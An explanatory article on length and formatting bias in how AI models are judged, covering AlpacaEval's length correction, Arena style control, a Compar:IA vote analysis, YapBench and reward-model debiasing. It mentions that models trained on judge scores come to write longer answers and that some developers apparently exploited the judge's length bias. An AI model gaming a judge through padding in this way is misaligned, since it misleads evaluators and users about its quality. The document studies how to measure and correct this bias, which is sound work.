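Here m is the model under evaluation and b is the baseline. As in the Bradley-Terry model, θ is a model's overall strength. The length difference d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh flattens out near 1 and −1, the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on m. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ adjusts how much that difficulty matters for each model.

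Dubois and colleagues fit the difficulty terms on all the models together, then hold them fixed and fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To correct a model's win rate, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

Suppose a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.5, φ_m = 1 and ψ_m − ψ_b = 1. On question 1, where γ is 0.5, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. On question 2, where γ is −0.5, it is two standard deviations longer.

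| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.96 | |
| Instruction term | +0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Predicted chance of winning | 68% | 49% | 59% |
| Chance without the length term | 50% | 27% | 38% |

Before the correction the model seems better than the baseline, and afterwards it seems worse.

On the real leaderboard, the correction reduced the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed win rates from 41 points to 10. The gap for the June 2023 GPT-4 shrank only from 14 points to 12, and Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points when asked for detail. The remaining gaps could be bias that the correction missed, or the detailed answers could be better.

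Models that wrote short answers moved up the leaderboard. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral with answers 28% longer than the baseline's fell 8 places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences, which is consistent with some developers having deliberately exploited the judge's bias.

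The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with that of human voters on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, which suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than the voters did. There was little room for improvement, though, and the gain is not quite significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

### Why this correction is possible

The proof by Xu and colleagues that verdicts can't separate length from quality doesn't apply here, because AlpacaEval scores each model rather than each answer. The verdicts on a model's longer and shorter answers can therefore determine φ.

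Suppose a model wins 50% of the time when its answers match the baseline's length and 70% of the time when they are one standard deviation longer. With the instruction term held constant, φ is about 1.1, and the regression attributes the whole difference to length. But if the model writes more on subjects it knows well, some of those 20 points reflect quality, and the correction removes those points too.

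φ can also come out too low. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which wordy answers were often less accurate and tended to come with signs of uncertainty. If a model writes more when it is uncertain, its long answers will tend to be worse, which hides part of the judge's bias. The instruction term doesn't fix either problem, because it describes how hard a question is for the baseline, not which questions a particular model answers well.

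The estimate also depends partly on a prior. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on large values of φ, so the fit attributes a model's results to its strength first and to length second. They report that the penalty makes no noticeable difference for ordinary models. It could matter more for a model whose answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because the verdicts on it provide little evidence about how it would do at equal length.

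### People also vote for longer answers

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, so any length bias in the votes is human. *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, August 2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

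The length feature starts from a relative difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Style control measures the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's length feature would treat both 20-token differences alike. Style control also estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each model.

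Length had the largest effect, and formatting had a smaller one. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

*RSI Arena* (2026) estimated a length coefficient of 0.249. Between two otherwise equal answers, an advantage of one unit on the final length feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When estimated separately for two stages of the voting, the coefficient was 0.169 in one, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.394 in the other, which is clearly positive.

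Training a judge to agree with votes like these could teach it to prefer longer answers. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, as when they include step-by-step reasoning. They hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena gives the same warning there, because better answers may also be more likely to have a positive tone.

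### A French leaderboard in 2026

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. It is also the default on Compar:IA, a French government site where people vote between anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 Compar:IA votes, leaving out ties and any text that appeared after the vote.

The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after allowing for which model wrote each answer. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. The last column covers the 127,092 votes that have data for every feature.

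| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Most of the formatting effects shrink as more features enter the model, because long answers also tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. The effect of lists is no longer significant in the last column. The overlap between length and formatting makes any single coefficient hard to interpret. It may also explain why length looks less important here than on Arena, since length had the largest coefficient before the language features entered the model.

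Extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones, the kind of diminishing return built into AlpacaEval's tanh curve. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% in conversations with one user message and by 3.1% in those with several. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this difference doesn't show that reading more makes them ignore formatting.

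These effects are small for any one vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to just under 53%. But a model that formats heavily gets the advantage in nearly every vote, and many models have similar scores, so the ranking can change a lot. With all the features included, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The public leaderboard uses its own correction, and in July 2026 some prominent models moved further there.

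| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The new position of GPT-5.3 may seem more plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is still far below the lighter Flash Lite. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. Over 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was 0.717 without correction, 0.703 after correcting for formatting and 0.635 after correcting for everything. The formatting correction lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, though never by a statistically significant amount.

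These results give no reason to think that the corrected ranking measures ability better. They also don't show that the uncorrected one does, since mathematics or science benchmarks don't test whether bold text and headers make an answer more useful to a reader. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Unlike many of the language model judges that Xu and colleagues tested, the voters had no measurable position bias. They chose the model labeled A in 49.94% of votes.

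### A good ranking from unreliable verdicts

A judge can rank models correctly while getting many individual verdicts wrong, because its errors average out. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of instructions, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, making errors at random. The judge will choose A on 54% of the instructions (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), and over 805 instructions it will rank A ahead about 99% of the time. AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that any single verdict is correct.

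Dubois and colleagues also replaced the judge with Claude 3 Opus and then Mistral Large. Five models kept the same order under all three judges. But the corrected win rate of the June 2023 GPT-4 was 20.5% with Opus and 34.3% with Mistral, so the judges probably disagreed about many of the same answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* proposes that a model's score should not depend on the judge, a goal that the order of these five models meets but their win rates don't.

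Human votes are also hard to predict from a ranking. On Compar:IA, a statistical model using the two language models' scores and all the style features predicted the winner of only 64% of votes, even though the researchers had fitted it to those same votes. Length and language features added less than a percentage point to its accuracy.

A leaderboard can also give the wrong odds for a particular pair of models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If that factor multiplies the gap in scores, a predicted win rate of 60% should be about 64%. They suggest this happens because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the ranking, but it matters to a developer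 who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one.

### Answers that grow during training

Developers often cite the verdicts of language model judges as evidence that training on preferences improved a model. *Style Outweighs Substance*, published in 2025, compared such verdicts with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

Some training makes a model write more. This happened with DPO in the test by Hu and colleagues, and with the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained. The critics are the clearer case because their reward came directly from a judge's verdicts. With DPO, the extra length may come from the training method, the preferences in the data, or both.

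Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, to measure excess length on 304 prompts where a short answer is enough, such as simple factual questions and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, then counted how many more characters a model used. If the shortest answer is "Paris", a response of 85 characters scores 80.

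Across 76 assistants, the typical excess varied about tenfold. Extra text is easier to call unnecessary here than on open questions, where it may be useful. But the assistants differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the excess comes from training on judges' scores.

### Removing length from a reward model

Many training methods use a reward model, which scores one answer at a time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias. They used school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. A language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

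A reward model from 2023 could hardly tell the ordinary correct solutions from the incorrect ones, yet it usually preferred the long correct version. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A developer who adds a length penalty, assuming that every reward model favors long answers, could make these newer models worse.

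The researchers instead removed length from the model's internal representation of an answer. Before giving a score, a reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector h. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over the long correct solutions and over the short ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to have length 1, gives a direction p that represents length. They then subtracted the part of each vector that lies along that direction:

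h′ = h − (p · h)p

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the reward is their sum, and p is (0.6, 0.8). A short answer has the vector (2, 1) and a reward of 3. A longer version has the vector (3.2, 2.6) and a reward of 5.8. For the short answer, p · h is 2, so subtracting 2p leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the long one, p · h is 4, and subtracting 4p leaves the same vector, so both versions now get a reward of 0.2.

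This resembles the paired design of Xu and colleagues and has the same weakness. If the expansion also makes the reasoning clearer, p will represent clarity as well as length, and the correction will remove both.

The correction narrowed the gap between long and short solutions without making the reward models less accurate on the short ones. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, did not fall significantly. The same method reduced position bias and a bias against answers that express uncertainty. It did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, or for preferences about the writing style of particular models. Fein and colleagues conclude that a single direction captures length well enough for this kind of correction, but not these more complicated preferences.

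Other corrections estimate the relationship between length and reward across all questions, then subtract the part of the reward that length predicts. Fein and colleagues point out that this may not help when a program chooses among several answers to one question. Length and reward can be unrelated overall even if the model favors long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

### Rubric scores as rewards

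A developer can also replace the reward model with a judge that checks each answer against a rubric. The reward then comes from stated criteria instead of a general preference, which may favor longer answers. Pombal and colleagues report that this practice is becoming more common.

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores medical conversations in this way, uses detailed rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different yes-or-no criteria, or almost ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, following instructions and communication. Each has a weight that the judge doesn't see, and some lower the score when an answer meets them.

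A rubric like this could still encourage long answers, because only its penalties discourage covering too much. None of the studies described here measured how training on rubric scores changed answer length, so such training could make answers longer or shorter.

The reward also depends on how accurately the judge applies the rubric. HealthBench includes a test of how well judges match physicians. Pombal and colleagues tested five judges on it, and all scored above 0.6, within the range that the benchmark's developers reported for good judges. Judges with these scores can still disagree with physicians on many individual criteria.

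Some errors favor the judge's own answers. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, compared with a majority vote of the five judges. GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to overrate its own answers on a criterion as those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, so it was less likely to overrate its own answers than others'. The reference verdicts came from the judges' vote, not from physicians, so the ratios measure how far a judge departs from other models, and all five could share the same mistake.

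Self-preference was stronger on penalties than on positive criteria, and stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. The bias on penalties is a problem for training because penalties are the part of the rubric that can discourage unnecessary or harmful additions.

Self-preference affects training and leaderboards differently. Training methods often compare several drafts from the same model, so a judge that adds 4 points to all of them doesn't change their ranking. But if the judge and the model make the same mistake, a draft with that mistake can score as high as a correct one, and training then doesn't favor the correct draft.

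Strict judges cause a different problem. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, judges passed fewer than half of the criteria that people considered met. If a judge passes 40% of the criteria an answer meets and 5% of those it doesn't, meeting a criterion worth 3 points raises the expected reward by 1.05 points (3 × 0.35). Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but it takes more drafts to distinguish a real improvement from the judge's errors.
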